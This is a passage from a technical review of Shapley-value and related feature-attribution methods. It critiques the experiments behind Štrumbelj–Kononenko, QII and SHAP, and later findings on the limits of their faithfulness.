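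They calculated the value of every coalition, which limits the approach to small numbers of features. With 14 features there are 16,384 coalitions, and explaining 162 people from the adult data set took TabPFN about three days in its more accurate setting. Faster estimates make the conditional game more practical but do not show whether it is the right one. Olsen and Christensen adopt it as standard and leave the interventional game aside.

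In 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for reporting five choices that account for many of the differences between methods. For Shapley methods, the most important is usually the value function, which defines the game by specifying what it means for a feature to be absent. Integrated gradients requires a reference and a path, LIME requires a distribution of altered inputs, and layer-wise relevance propagation requires a rule for passing a quantity back through the network. Under the 2016 transparency schema, auditors were already supposed to state their intervention distribution, but SHAP's single name and unique solution made that step easy to skip.

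## What the original experiments tested

Only an experiment can show whether the numbers in an explanation describe the model, since a checklist just records which game produced them. Such a test requires independent knowledge of how much each feature influenced the prediction. Some of the original experiments had this knowledge, but most measured something else.

### Approximation errors and running times

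Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that the evaluation in their 2010 paper covers only approximation errors and running times. They trained eight types of classifier on 23 data sets. The classifiers were a decision tree, naive Bayes, a support vector machine, a neural network, a random forest, logistic regression, and boosted versions of naive Bayes and the decision tree. Eight of the data sets were artificial, 14 came from a public repository, and one contained the records of 849 cancer patients. In the abstract, they call the explanations "intuitive and useful", but approximation errors and running times don't show that an explanation is either.

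The sampled contributions came close to the exact ones, but this does not test the definition, because both sets of numbers come from it.

### Examples with a known rule

Štrumbelj and Kononenko discuss individual examples to show that the explanations are useful. The artificial data sets allow the best check because the rule that determines the labels is known. In the Monks1 data set, the label is 1 if the first two attributes are equal or the fifth attribute is 1. The other three attributes are irrelevant. The boosted decision tree learned this rule, so readers can work out what its explanations should be.

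The first two attributes have three possible values each and the fifth has four, so with uniform masking the base value is 1/2. In the 2010 example, the first two attributes are equal and the fifth is 2. Revealing one of the first two leaves the average score unchanged, because the other still matches it one time in three, but revealing both makes the result certain. Revealing that the fifth attribute is 2 rules out one way of getting a 1, which lowers the average score from 1/2 to 1/3.

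In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain another Monks1 instance, for which a neural network had learned the rule. Here the fifth attribute is 1 and the first two are again equal, so either condition is enough. The exact contributions for a perfect classifier are:

| Instance | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010: first two equal, fifth is 2 | 0.306 | 0.306 | −0.111 | 0.5 |
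| 2014: first two equal, fifth is 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's descriptions agree with these values. In 2010 they report that the value 2 counts against label 1, and in 2014 they report that the network uses both conditions. They discuss only the general pattern and do not compare the numbers with the rule. In the 2014 example, the method also has a clear advantage over one-feature masking, which would assign zero to every attribute because no single change alters the result.

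Naive Bayes provides a second check on the same data. Neither of the first two attributes predicts the label on its own, and naive Bayes cannot represent the condition that the two are equal. The explanation of its prediction should therefore assign both attributes a contribution of zero, as it does in the 2014 example.

A known rule helps in checking an explanation only if the classifier has learned the rule. On Monks2, the decision tree was right 65% of the time, slightly less than the 67% from always guessing the more common label. Comparing its explanation with the Monks2 rule would therefore test the tree rather than the explanation. Naive Bayes was right 92% of the time on a data set with conditionally independent features, so the rule for that data set matches what the classifier does much better.

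A classifier's accuracy does not determine which explanation of it is correct. In an artificial data set from the 2014 paper, the label is 1 if $A_1 > 0.5$, $A_2 > 0.7$ or $A_3 < 0.4$, and two further features are exact copies of $A_1$ and $A_2$. A neural network and a set of bagged decision trees (trees trained on random samples of the data) both predicted the label well. The network's explanation credited both the originals and the copies, while the trees' explanation credited only one of each pair. Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude that the explanations reveal what each model has learned. This is plausible, but knowing the rule is not enough to confirm it, because a classifier that uses $A_1$ and one that uses its copy make the same predictions on these data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko could have checked by looking at which features the trees use.

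They missed a chance to check their numbers on a similar data set without the copies. They plotted each feature's importance to a decision tree and described the first three features as equally important. If the features are uniform and the thresholds are the same as before, those three would have importances of 0.46, 0.35 and 0.41 for a perfect classifier. The difference may be hard to see on a small plot, or the tree may have learned a slightly different rule. The explanation correctly showed that the two irrelevant features had almost no importance for the tree. It also showed that a neural network had overfitted and used them a little.

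Readers can check the explanation of logistic regression on the exclusive-or data against the model's form. The model's log-odds are a weighted sum, so if it learns nothing from a feature, that feature's weight and contribution are both close to zero. The explanation of a support vector machine trained on purely random data is harder to judge. It shows several influential feature values, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko take as a sign of overfitting. Because the data follow no rule, whatever the machine learned is useless, but this does not show whether the explanation describes what the machine learned.

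### Birds, passengers and patients

The examples from real data have no known rule, but some of the classifiers are simple enough to read. In the Zoo data set, a decision tree and a random forest both classify an animal as a bird. According to the explanations, the tree relies only on the animal's feathers, while the forest also uses its two legs, its lack of teeth and its lack of hair. Anyone can verify the tree's explanation by following the branches. The forest's explanation is a reasonable description of birds, but that isn't evidence that it describes how the forest classifies them.

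Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared their explanation of the naive Bayes prediction for the Titanic passenger with one derived from the model's own formula. They found the two very similar, allowing for the formula's use of logarithms. This is one of the few comparisons with an independent account of the model, although they made it by eye and for only one passenger. The neural network predicted a lower chance of survival for her, and its explanation attributes this to a much larger negative contribution from travelling third class, but they had no independent account of the network to compare this with.

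The last example explains why a random forest predicts that a patient's breast cancer will not recur. The low number of positive lymph nodes contributes most to this prediction, and the lack of invasion into vessels and tissue also supports it. The only significant contribution against it comes from the high proportion of removed nodes that were positive. Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that oncologists found this type of explanation "very useful", but do not report how many oncologists they asked, what they asked them or what the alternative was.

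The doctors' approval is not evidence of faithfulness, and this case needed closer examination because the number and proportion of positive nodes are closely related. Uniform masking treats them as unrelated, so it evaluates the forest on patients who have no positive nodes but a high proportion of them.

### The experiment with 122 students

The 2014 paper includes a controlled experiment with an objective outcome measure. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave computer science students seven examples of a rule's inputs and outputs and asked them to predict the output for four new cases. The students had eight minutes per task and could use only pencil and paper. Each student did one task without explanations and then one with them. The explanations gave each input's contribution for the seven examples, but not for the four test cases.

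The experiment used two tasks. In one, the number of times a cricket chirps per minute depends only on the temperature, not on the cricket's length or the humidity. In the other, the percentage of insects killed depends on the type and amount of insecticide but not on the temperature. In the first variant of the experiment, 56 first-year students did the same task twice. In the second, 52 first-year students and 14 fourth-year students with data mining experience did one task without explanations and the other with them.

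Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the errors, with lower ranks for better predictions. From the average ranks, one can estimate the chance that a random answer given with explanations is better than a random answer given without them, where 50% means no effect:

| Students | Task | Average rank without | Average rank with | Chance that the answer with explanations is better | Reported p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
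| First-year, same task twice | Crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 | 79% | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| First-year, same task twice | Insecticide | 29.50 | 26.50 | 55% | 0.00023 |
| First-year, different tasks | Crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 | 68% | 0.0000064 |
| First-year, different tasks | Insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 | 59% | 0.015 |
| Fourth-year, different tasks | Crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 | 58% | 0.049 |
| Fourth-year, different tasks | Insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 | 69% | 0.012 |

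The students did better with explanations in all six comparisons, but the p values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The first row comes from 28 students, each compared with themselves. Even if all of them had improved, the Wilcoxon test (a comparison based on ranks) could not have given a two-sided p value below about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Štrumbelj and Kononenko must have counted each student's four answers as separate observations, although a student who understands the rule will probably do well on all four. In the extreme case where four answers from one student carry no more information than one, the p values for first-year students with different tasks would be about 0.02 for crickets and 0.3 for insecticide.

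Another weakness is that students always saw the explanations in the second task, after they had practised on the first. Štrumbelj and Kononenko recognise this problem in the first variant and consider it solved in the second variant, where the second task was new. But a student who struggled with one such task may have learned to look for irrelevant columns in the next. A group that did both tasks without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

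The published list of test cases also contains apparent errors. It gives 94% as the correct answer for 100 ml of insecticide B and 2% for 400 ml of insecticide C, although C is stronger. The two answers were probably swapped. The last test case involves an insecticide D that does not appear in any of the examples. If Štrumbelj and Kononenko scored the students against these printed answers, students who understood the rule would have had larger errors on some cases. More likely, the mistakes are only in the article.

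The experiment measured one part of understanding a model, the ability to predict what a rule will do in new cases. This is better evidence of understanding than asking people whether they like an explanation. However, the researchers made up the rules, which had three inputs each, and no student had to understand a trained classifier. In the cricket task, the contributions of length and humidity were zero in every example, so the explanations mainly showed the students which columns to ignore, and a one-sentence hint might have helped just as much.

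The experiment also cannot show that people need Shapley values. The cricket rule is additive, so masking one feature at a time gives the same contributions, yet the effect among first-year students was larger in the cricket task than in the insecticide task. The experiment did not test faithfulness either, because all the contributions students received were correct.

### QII and the removal of gender

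Datta and colleagues compared QII with measures of association. They used the adult data set and a second one called arrests, taken from a long-running survey of young Americans, and trained four kinds of classifier on each. In the first data set the classifiers predict a high income, and in the second a history of arrest. They trained every classifier twice, once with gender among its inputs and once without, and measured how strongly gender was related to the results:

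| Data and classifier | Correlation, gender included | Correlation, gender removed | QII, gender included | QII, gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Adult, random forest | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
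| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Arrests, random forest | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 | 0 |

Removing gender hardly changed the correlation, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Two other measures of association, mutual information and the Jaccard index, were just as stable, but the disparate impact ratio rose from 0.302 to 0.377 for the decision tree on the adult data and fell from 0.335 to 0.228 for the one on the arrests data.

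The zeros in the last column follow from the definition of QII, as Datta and colleagues point out, because changing gender cannot change the output of a classifier that does not take gender as an input. One-feature masking and the Štrumbelj–Kononenko method would also give zeros. The conditional game might not, because it can give credit to a feature that the classifier does not receive. The test therefore shows that QII differs from correlation, but not that its nonzero values are good measures of influence.

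The column for classifiers that do receive gender is more informative. On the adult data, all four classifiers have nearly the same correlation with gender, but redrawing gender changes 4.4% of the support vector machine's decisions and 1.2% of the random forest's. An auditor who looked only at the correlations would miss this difference. However, because the percentages come from redrawing one input at a time, they would understate the role of gender in a classifier that also receives it in another form, such as a column that distinguishes husbands from wives.

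### Planted discrimination

In another experiment, Datta and colleagues built discrimination into the system. They gave everyone in the data a random ZIP code and designated a fraction $f$ of the codes as discriminatory. Anyone from the protected group with such a code automatically received a negative decision. As $f$ increased, the influence of gender in the adult data rose almost linearly, while the influence of marital status, previously the most influential input, fell. They repeated the experiment on the arrests data with race and drug history.

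Here the right answer is available in advance. Because the codes are random, a share $f$ of the population falls under the planted rule, whatever their other features. The average influence of gender is therefore

$$(1-f)\,\iota_0 + f\,\iota_1,$$

where $\iota_0$ is its average influence without the rule and $\iota_1$ its average influence where the rule applies. This is a straight line in $f$. Marital status loses influence because it can no longer affect the decisions on women with a discriminatory code. The results agree with both expectations, so the experiment is a good check that the measure responds to real discrimination in the right direction. Datta and colleagues could also have calculated the slope and compared it with their estimates, but they only describe the shape of the line.

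The paper does not report the influence of the ZIP code itself, which would have been a more demanding test. When none or all of the codes are discriminatory, redrawing the code changes nothing, so its influence from the planted rule is zero. Between those extremes, the influence should rise, peak when half of the codes are discriminatory, and then fall. The planted rule also uses gender directly, so the experiment does not cover the kind of real redlining in which a company can use only the ZIP code and still discriminate, because the code stands in for race.

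### Which inputs cause a gap between groups

Datta and colleagues also measured each input's influence on the gap between men and women in the adult data and between racial groups in the arrests data. Their chart for the adult data shows influences of −0.09 for marital status, −0.07 for gender and 0.09 for relationship (a person's role in the household), among others. They explain that most inputs have a negative influence and that redrawing them would reduce the gap.

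This is the opposite of the definition in equation 8 of the QII paper, which gives such inputs a positive influence. The chart probably shows the change in the gap after redrawing, since it also marks the original level of discrimination. If so, the explanation in the text is right and only the sign is inconsistent. But a reader who applied the equation to the chart would conclude that marital status narrows the gap between men's and women's results, when it widens it.

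The same problem affects the arrests data. The chart gives drug history a value of 0.08. Under equation 8, a positive value would mean that using drug history widens the gap between racial groups, but Datta and colleagues conclude that using it makes the decisions fairer, because redrawing it would widen the gap.

They also conclude that a classifier that did not use most of the inputs in the adult data would be fairer. Redrawing an input cannot establish this, because it does not change the trained classifier. A company that gives up an input would normally train a new classifier, which can make up for the loss with other inputs. For example, redrawing gender narrowed the gap by 0.07, but removing gender and retraining left the correlation between gender and the predictions almost unchanged.

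### Mr. X, Mr. Y and Mr. Z

For the last QII examples, Datta and colleagues used Shapley values and decision forests to produce reports on three individuals with surprising results. Mr. X is a 23-year-old from Vietnam with a capital gain of more than $14,000. The classifier predicts that he has a low income, although only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 have a low income. Datta and colleagues suggest that he might suspect his ethnicity or country of origin caused the result. According to the report, the main reasons were his marital status, relationship and education.

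Mr. Y is 27, works in fishing, and has a capital gain of more than $41,000 but only a preschool education. The classifier also predicts a low income for him. His occupation had the most influence, and Datta and colleagues find it interesting that his low level of education was not very important. But the data set records education in two columns, one as a number and one in words. The chart ranks the number just behind occupation among the reasons for the low prediction, and the version in words near the other end. Their comment seems to be based on only one of these columns, and someone who read the whole chart could conclude that his education was important.

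Mr. Z comes from the arrests data. He is a Black man born in 1984 with no history of drug use or smoking, and the classifier predicts that he has been arrested. Race, year of birth and gender have the most influence on this prediction. Datta and colleagues conclude that the classifier actively uses race. This is sound, because the interventional game assigns zero influence to any input the classifier ignores.

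A single query, with Mr. Z's race changed and everything else left as it is, would show whether he would have received a different prediction if he were white. The Shapley value of race does not prove that he would have. Datta and colleagues do not report this query, or whether Mr. X's result changes when they change his marital status. Such queries would have let them compare the reports with the classifier's actual behaviour towards these three people. As it stands, the examples show what a transparency report looks like and which questions it might raise, but nobody in the position of Mr. X, Mr. Y or Mr. Z read one.

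### SHAP and human intuition

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP values agree with the way people assign credit. They described two simple scoring rules to participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They assumed that a good explanation should match the explanations of people who understand the model. This is a stricter standard than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, because the participants knew the whole rule.

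In the first study, 30 participants divided a patient's sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 2 with both symptoms, 5 with either alone and 0 with neither. Each symptom changes the score by 5 if it is added first and by −3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.

The second study had 52 participants and used a story about three men who together earn a dollar for every question that the best of them gets right. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men could each have earned $4 alone, so they split that $4 equally, and the first man gets the extra dollar.

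Lundberg and Lee report much stronger agreement between people and SHAP than between people and LIME or DeepLIFT, but they don't give a percentage. Their charts show only the most common answer, so it isn't clear how many of the 30 or 52 participants gave it.

The sickness study is a weak test of the Shapley value in particular. The symptoms play identical roles, so anyone who divides the score of 2 fairly will give each symptom 1 without considering coalitions. This division also doesn't show the most important fact about the rule, that curing only one of the symptoms would raise the score from 2 to 5. The story about the three men is a harder test because their contributions differ. But it is about who deserves the money, and people may well agree with SHAP's answer without learning from it how a model behaves.

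Lundberg and Lee also ran a test without human participants. Each method selected pixels to remove from an image of an 8 so that a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits would read it as a 3. They masked 20% of the pixels in 20 random images and measured how far the network's log-odds moved from 8 towards 3. The methods closer to Shapley values did better, including a newer version of DeepLIFT that approximates them.

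This experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness than the user studies do, because it compares the attributions with what the network does when the input changes. But it covers only one network and one pair of digits, and the methods explained different quantities. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained the layer before the final probabilities, while SHAP and LIME explained the probabilities. Removing many pixels also produces images unlike those the network was trained on, so a large change in the log-odds may partly reflect how the network handles unusual images.

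### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Independent knowledge of the true influence |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence on artificial data (2010) | Sampled contributions with exact ones | No, both follow the same definition |
| Monks1 (2010 and 2014) | Explanations with the rule behind the labels | Yes, where the classifier had learned the rule |
| Redundant features (2014) | Explanations of two accurate classifiers | Partly, the rule cannot separate a feature from its copy |
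| Logistic regression on exclusive-or (2010) | An explanation with the model's inability to learn the rule | Yes, from the form of the model |
| Support vector machine on random data (2010) | An explanation with the absence of any rule | No |
| Zoo (2010) | Explanations of a decision tree and a random forest | For the tree only |
| Titanic (2010) | The general explanation of naive Bayes with the model's own | Yes, for naive Bayes but not for the neural network |
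| Cancer patient (2010) | Nothing beyond the oncologists' opinion | No |
| 122 students (2014) | Prediction errors with and without explanations | Yes, but every explanation was correct |
| Removal of gender (2016) | QII with measures of association | Only for the zeros |
| Planted discrimination (2016) | Influence as more ZIP codes discriminate | Yes, for the direction and shape of the change |
| Gaps between groups (2016) | The gap before and after redrawing each input | No |
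| Mr. X, Mr. Y and Mr. Z (2016) | Reports with what the three might expect | No |
| Sickness score and prize money (2017) | Three methods with people's division of credit | The rule was known, but not a single correct division |
| Handwritten digits (2017) | Changes in log-odds after masking pixels | No, only the network's response to masking |

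## Later tests of faithfulness and the limits they found

People who read an attribution usually draw conclusions that go beyond the numbers. They take a zero to mean that the feature made no difference, or expect the score to fall if a feature with a large positive contribution changes. Later researchers tested such conclusions, often on models small enough to analyze completely, and found several unreliable.

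### What a contribution of zero can hide

A feature can affect the score and still get zero, because its positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose a model has two binary features and the scores below, and a masked feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The instance is (1, 1) and the base value is 0.375. Revealing feature 1 first lowers the average score by 0.125, to 0.25. Revealing it after feature 2 raises the average by 0.125, from 0.375 to 0.5. Feature 1 therefore gets a Shapley value of 0, and feature 2 gets the whole 0.125 difference between the score and the base value. Yet changing feature 1 from 1 to 0 would halve the score. Unary QII, which replaces feature 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, gives feature 1 an influence of 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125.

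For any model with two binary features and uniform masking, the Shapley value of feature 1 at (1, 1) is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{8}\Big(3\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big] + \big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]\Big).$$

The first bracket is the effect of feature 1 in the actual case. The second is its effect in a different case, where feature 2 is 0. Here they are 0.25 and −0.75, so the sum is zero.

The effect in the actual case has three quarters of the weight in this formula, but its share shrinks as features are added. Imagine that the features join at random times between 0 and 1. When feature 1 joins at time $t$, any other feature has its actual value with probability $(1+t)/2$, because it has either joined already or happens to draw that value. The probability that all the others have their actual values is therefore

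$$\int_0^1 \Big(\frac{1+t}{2}\Big)^{n-1} dt = \frac{2\,(1-2^{-n})}{n},$$

which is 75% for two features, 47% for four and 20% for ten. With ten binary features, four fifths of the weight goes to the feature's effect in cases other than the one being explained.

Four features are enough for one feature's contributions to cancel completely in a classifier that returns only 0 or 1. Suppose the classifier returns 1 if the first three features are all equal and feature 4 is 1, or if they are not all equal and feature 4 is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the result is 1, and changing any one of the four features turns it into 0. Yet the Shapley value is 1/6 for each of the first three features and 0 for feature 4. With feature 4 masked, the average output is always 1/2. With feature 4 kept, it is 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 when the analyst also keeps none, one, two or three of the others, respectively. The Shapley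 value weights these four cases equally, and their mean is also 1/2.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a regression example in which the only feature that matters gets a SHAP score of zero. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, 3/2 at (0, 1) and −1/2 at (0, 0). At (1, 1), changing feature 2 has no effect unless feature 1 changes too, but feature 2 gets a score of 1/4 and feature 1 gets 0. They also state that output changes of up to 0.5 do not count as changes. This undermines the example, because going from (1, 1) to (0, 1) changes the output by exactly 0.5 and so would not count. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, repeat the example but count every change, which removes the problem.

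The misplaced contribution can be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the two outputs for feature 1 = 0 with $1+2\alpha$ and $1-6\alpha$. Feature 1 still gets a Shapley value of 0, and feature 2 gets $\alpha$.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

These examples are part of a longer series of criticisms of Shapley-based explanations by researchers who work on logical explanations. Their standard is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction.

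*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, and can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show how to construct such cases for arbitrarily large numbers of features. Three of their examples, with contributions to the score for label 1 under uniform masking, are:

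| When the classifier returns 1 | Instance | Relevant features | Contributions of features 1, 2, 3 (and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 is 0 and feature 1 is 1, or feature 3 is 1 and feature 2 is 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
| As above, except that features 1 and 2 must both be 1 if feature 3 is 0, and feature 4 selects between them if it is 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | −0.125, −0.333, 0.083, 0 |
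| Exactly two of the first three features are 1, and feature 4 is 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 2, 3 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 |

In the first example, feature 3 is a switch that selects which of the other two features to use. Both of those are 1, so flipping the switch alone changes nothing. Flipping it together with feature 1 changes the result, so it is relevant. A user would be wrong to take its Shapley value of zero to mean that it is never involved.

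In the last example, the largest contribution belongs to an irrelevant feature, but it makes sense as a share of the change in the average score. The classifier can return 1 only if feature 4 is 1, so learning that it is 1 doubles the chance of that result as long as the first three features don't rule it out. Feature 4 counted in favour of label 1, and the instance got label 0 for other reasons. The same was true of income for the young person with a high income whom the age-and-income classifier rejected. Youth alone guarantees rejection, so income is irrelevant, and its contribution of −1/8 showed that it counted in the person's favour. The example does show that the feature with the largest number, whatever its sign, is not necessarily the main reason for a result.

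How common are these mismatches? Huang and Marques-Silva prove lower bounds that they describe as fairly loose. For a relevant feature with a zero contribution, the bound with an odd number $n$ of features is $2^{2^{(n-1)/2}} - 2$ functions. With five features that is 14 functions out of more than four billion, so the bound says almost nothing about frequency. For three binary features one can simply count, because there are only 256 possible functions. For any given instance and feature, they divide as follows:

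| | Contribution is zero | Contribution is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Feature is irrelevant | 16 | 54 |
| Feature is relevant | 8 | 178 |

A third of the zero Shapley values belong to relevant features, and more than three quarters of the irrelevant features get a nonzero value. These proportions do not carry over to practice, because trained classifiers are not random functions, but they do show that mismatches between Shapley values and relevance are not isolated exceptions.

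*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the obvious objection, that relevance and Shapley values may be different measures of importance that need not agree. It answers that no sensible meaning can attach to a score of zero for a feature of paramount importance, and that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had made much stronger claims for the method. The second point is fair. Their claim that the axioms guarantee a reflection of any effect cannot survive these examples. Their narrower statement that a feature without influence gets zero does survive, because the "irrelevant" features with nonzero contributions do influence the classifier on other inputs. The objection is therefore right about irrelevant features and wrong about zeros. (The NeurIPS conference rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's paper in 2023, and they recommend that readers look at the public reviews.)

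### Repairing the game

None of these critics blames the Shapley value itself. Létoffé and colleagues keep it but change the game it is applied to. Their simplest fix replaces the model's output with 1 where it matches the output for the instance being explained and with 0 where it doesn't.

This helps because some of the most striking counterexamples treat class labels as numbers. In one from Marques-Silva and colleagues, both relevant features get contributions of 0, while the two irrelevant ones get −0.042 and −0.208. The prediction is 1 and the contributions add up to −0.25, so the average output must be 1.25, which is impossible if the only labels are 0 and 1. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues describes a classifier with labels 0, 1, 4 and 7 that returns 1 exactly when feature 1 is 1. When the labels are averaged as numbers, the three features get contributions of 0, 0.083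 and −0.5. If the analyst explains the score for label 1 instead, the contributions are 1/2, 0 and 0, as they should be.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained the score for one chosen label from the start, and QII can explain the probability of keeping a decision. So for classifiers that return only labels, the first repair is what the two original methods already did. It is still a useful warning to anyone who passes numbered categories to SHAP software. It does not fix the three examples in the table above, because their outputs are already 0 or 1, as Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge.

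The stronger repair by Létoffé and colleagues gives a coalition of features a worth of 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the switch example, the values become 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and in the example with the misleading feature 4, the first three features get 1/3 each. The values are the same if a coalition is instead worth 1 when changing its features can alter the prediction. This equality, which they present as a new theorem, is the agreement between revealing features and replacing them, applied to a game where every worth is 0 or 1.

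Like the game of Biradar and colleagues, this one ignores probability and cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the repaired values are NP-hard to compute (no known algorithm is fast on every case) for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values have a fast exact algorithm. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any measure that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would reveal whether a feature is relevant, and deciding that is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers.

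### What happens if the feature changes

A positive contribution suggests that changing the feature would lower the score. In a variant of the four-feature example that replaces "all equal" with "all 1", the classifier returns 1 if the first three features are all 1 and feature 4 is 1, or if they are not all 1 and feature 4 is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1), feature 4 gets −0.03, which suggests that changing it would raise the score, but changing it to 0 lowers the result from 1 to 0. Under uniform masking, this reversal cannot happen with three or fewer binary features and an output of 0 or 1, because the feature's effect when the others keep their actual values gets more than half the weight. With ten features, that effect gets only a fifth of the weight.

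When a feature has many possible values, its contribution also does not determine how the score behaves near the instance. For example, if a model's score equals a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1, and the instance has the value 0.75, the contribution is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A second model adds a zigzag to this score. The zigzag is zero at 0.75, falls at a rate of 2 between 0.7 and 0.8, and returns to zero on either side, so that it averages zero over the whole range. The contribution is still 0.25, but raising the feature to 0.8 increases the first model's score to 0.8 and reduces the second model's to 0.7.

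The contributions of the other features don't help to tell the models apart. The zigzag depends on only one feature, so in the interventional game the others get zero for it by the dummy axiom. The zigzag's value at the instance equals its average, so by efficiency that one feature also gets zero. By additivity, adding the zigzag to the model therefore doesn't change any feature's contribution.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It has three main conditions:

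- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and linear. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The possible models include ones that behave in one way near the instance and make up for it elsewhere, where the reference distribution also has some probability. Neural networks easily provide such models, whereas linear models do not.
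- The user wants to infer how the model behaves near the instance, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise the score.

Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing. The two models above have the same attributions, so a rule based only on attributions must treat them identically. If it outputs "the score rises" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for one model and $1-p$ for the other.

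This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be useful on the models people actually train, which may seldom have zigzags where they would mislead the analyst. An analyst who knows that the model is linear can recover the weight $\beta_i$ by dividing the contribution $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ by the feature's distance from its mean, as long as that distance is not zero. The attributions also keep their meaning, since they still divide the difference between this score and the average one among the features. The theorem does not count against querying the model directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then querying the model repeatedly for it. Two queries are enough to determine whether an income of 0.8 gets a higher score than one of 0.75.

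Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement among methods is therefore unavoidable. Shapley values satisfy completeness and linearity. The theorem limits what a user can infer from a single method that satisfies both, even if every other method agrees with it.

### Combinations that never occur

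Most of the model scores used to compute a Shapley value are for invented cases. In one pass through ten features, the sampling procedure scores the reference case, the instance and nine hybrids of the two. If the features are closely related, many hybrids will be unlike any case in the data.

Two features that always have the same value show how much can depend on this. Half the records are (0, 0), with a score of 0, and half are (1, 1), with a score of 1. For the instance (1, 1), whole records as replacements give feature 1 a contribution of

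$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[1 + f(1,0) - f(0,1)\big].$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, this can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and feature 2 gets the rest of the 1/2. The split depends entirely on the models' scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1), two combinations that never occur. No test on ordinary records could distinguish these models or show whether those scores came from learning or accident.

One of Kumar and colleagues' main objections in 2020 was that Shapley-based explanations can rely on a model's scores for unrealistic inputs. The model has not been trained on such inputs, so they doubt that these scores show how it handles real cases. Conditional masking avoids this problem but gives credit to features the model does not use, and Kumar and colleagues argue that fixing either approach requires causal knowledge that users seldom have. They also object that the contributions do not help with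 what people want explanations for, such as deciding what to change.

The usual reply is to choose the game to suit the purpose of the explanation. This works for an auditor, who needs to know whether a company's program would treat a woman who can lift heavy weights differently from a man who can, even if no such woman has applied yet. It works less well for a doctor who wants to know what drives a model's predictions for real patients, because no patient has a high proportion of positive lymph nodes and no positive nodes. A contribution that comes mostly from such combinations accurately describes the model's behaviour, but not its behaviour on real patients.

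Merrick and Taly reply that one should state which reference cases the explanation compares the instance with. This clarifies the question but does not remove the hybrids, since a mixture of two real people may be impossible. The logical repair has the same problem. Under the definition that Létoffé and colleagues use, a set of values guarantees a prediction only if the prediction holds for every combination of the other values, possible or not. A single hybrid with a different prediction is therefore enough to break a guarantee, whereas an average at least gives a rare hybrid little weight.

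Sarpong and Commey also consider it well documented that someone can deliberately build a model to make such explanations misleading.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. A faster fall counts as evidence of faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee's test on handwritten digits and the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues were both deletion tests.

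A test that removes features from a trained model has to mask them with replacement values. If it draws these from the same reference distribution as the explanation, the average score after deleting a set $S$ is $f(x) - w(S)$, where $w$ is the replacement game. The test therefore measures some of the same values of $w$ that the Shapley values summarise. It can show how well the Shapley values rank the features, but not that the masking method was right.

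For the man whom the moving company hired, the preferred ranking changes with the replacement values:

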